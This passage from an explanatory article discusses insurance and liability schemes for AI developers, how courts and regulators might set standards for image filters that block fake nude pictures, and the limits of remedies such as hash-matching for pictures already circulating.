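Nuclear power is the usual model for insuring larger losses. When private insurers would not cover reactors, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which put a government backstop behind the operators' own insurance. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants governments to require similar insurance for AI companies. CSIS supports a backstop but doubts that the nuclear version would suit AI. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors in known places, whereas thousands of businesses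 may use a single AI model.

Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure developers directly and charge them according to their risk, so that private insurers' reluctance would matter less. An article in Lawfare instead proposes making frontier developers jointly liable for catastrophic damage that one of them can't pay for. Each would then have a reason to worry about its competitors' safety, but careful companies would have to pay for damage caused by careless ones.

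None of these schemes can compensate anyone for a disaster that destroys the government or kills everyone. Such risks have to be prevented, and Ramakrishnan has become more worried about them. In 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature. Two years later, he considered regulation urgent because highly dangerous capabilities were emerging.

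### What counts as an adequate safeguard

Suppose a jury decides that an AI image company was negligent because its filter stopped only 70% of requests for fake nudes. The company now knows that 70% was too low, but not whether 90% would be enough. Another jury might disagree about the same filter. RAND warns that this kind of uncertainty could make some developers too cautious and lead others to neglect the risk.

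Industry bodies can help by publishing standards for courts to use. Ramakrishnan suggests a stricter rule for catastrophic harm, under which a developer would face extra liability if it did not use a precaution that a comparable company used and that might have prevented the harm. A similar rule for fake nudes would give companies a clearer standard to meet, but they would need to know which precautions their competitors use.

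A statute can state the required safeguard in advance, though the EU's new ban requires only "reasonable" measures. Requiring a filter to block a fixed percentage of attempts would be clearer, but the result would depend on how hard the testers tried to get around it. It would probably be most practical for a regulator to set a test and update it regularly, as long as passing doesn't protect a company that knows its filter is failing.

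### Pictures already in circulation

A victim can win her case and still find the picture online. In the minors' case against xAI and Stability AI, the people who made the pictures allegedly traded them with others, according to Michigan Public. A judge can order the companies to delete any copies they hold, but can't order unidentified people outside the case to do the same.

The most useful remedy is software that turns a picture into a *hash*, a kind of digital fingerprint. Platforms can then block matching uploads without the victim having to send them the picture. A court could make a toolmaker pay for a service that searches for copies, and removal laws can require platforms to act on what it finds. But these measures don't reach copies on private hard drives or in most encrypted chats, and someone who alters a saved picture enough to change its hash may be able to post it again years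 later.
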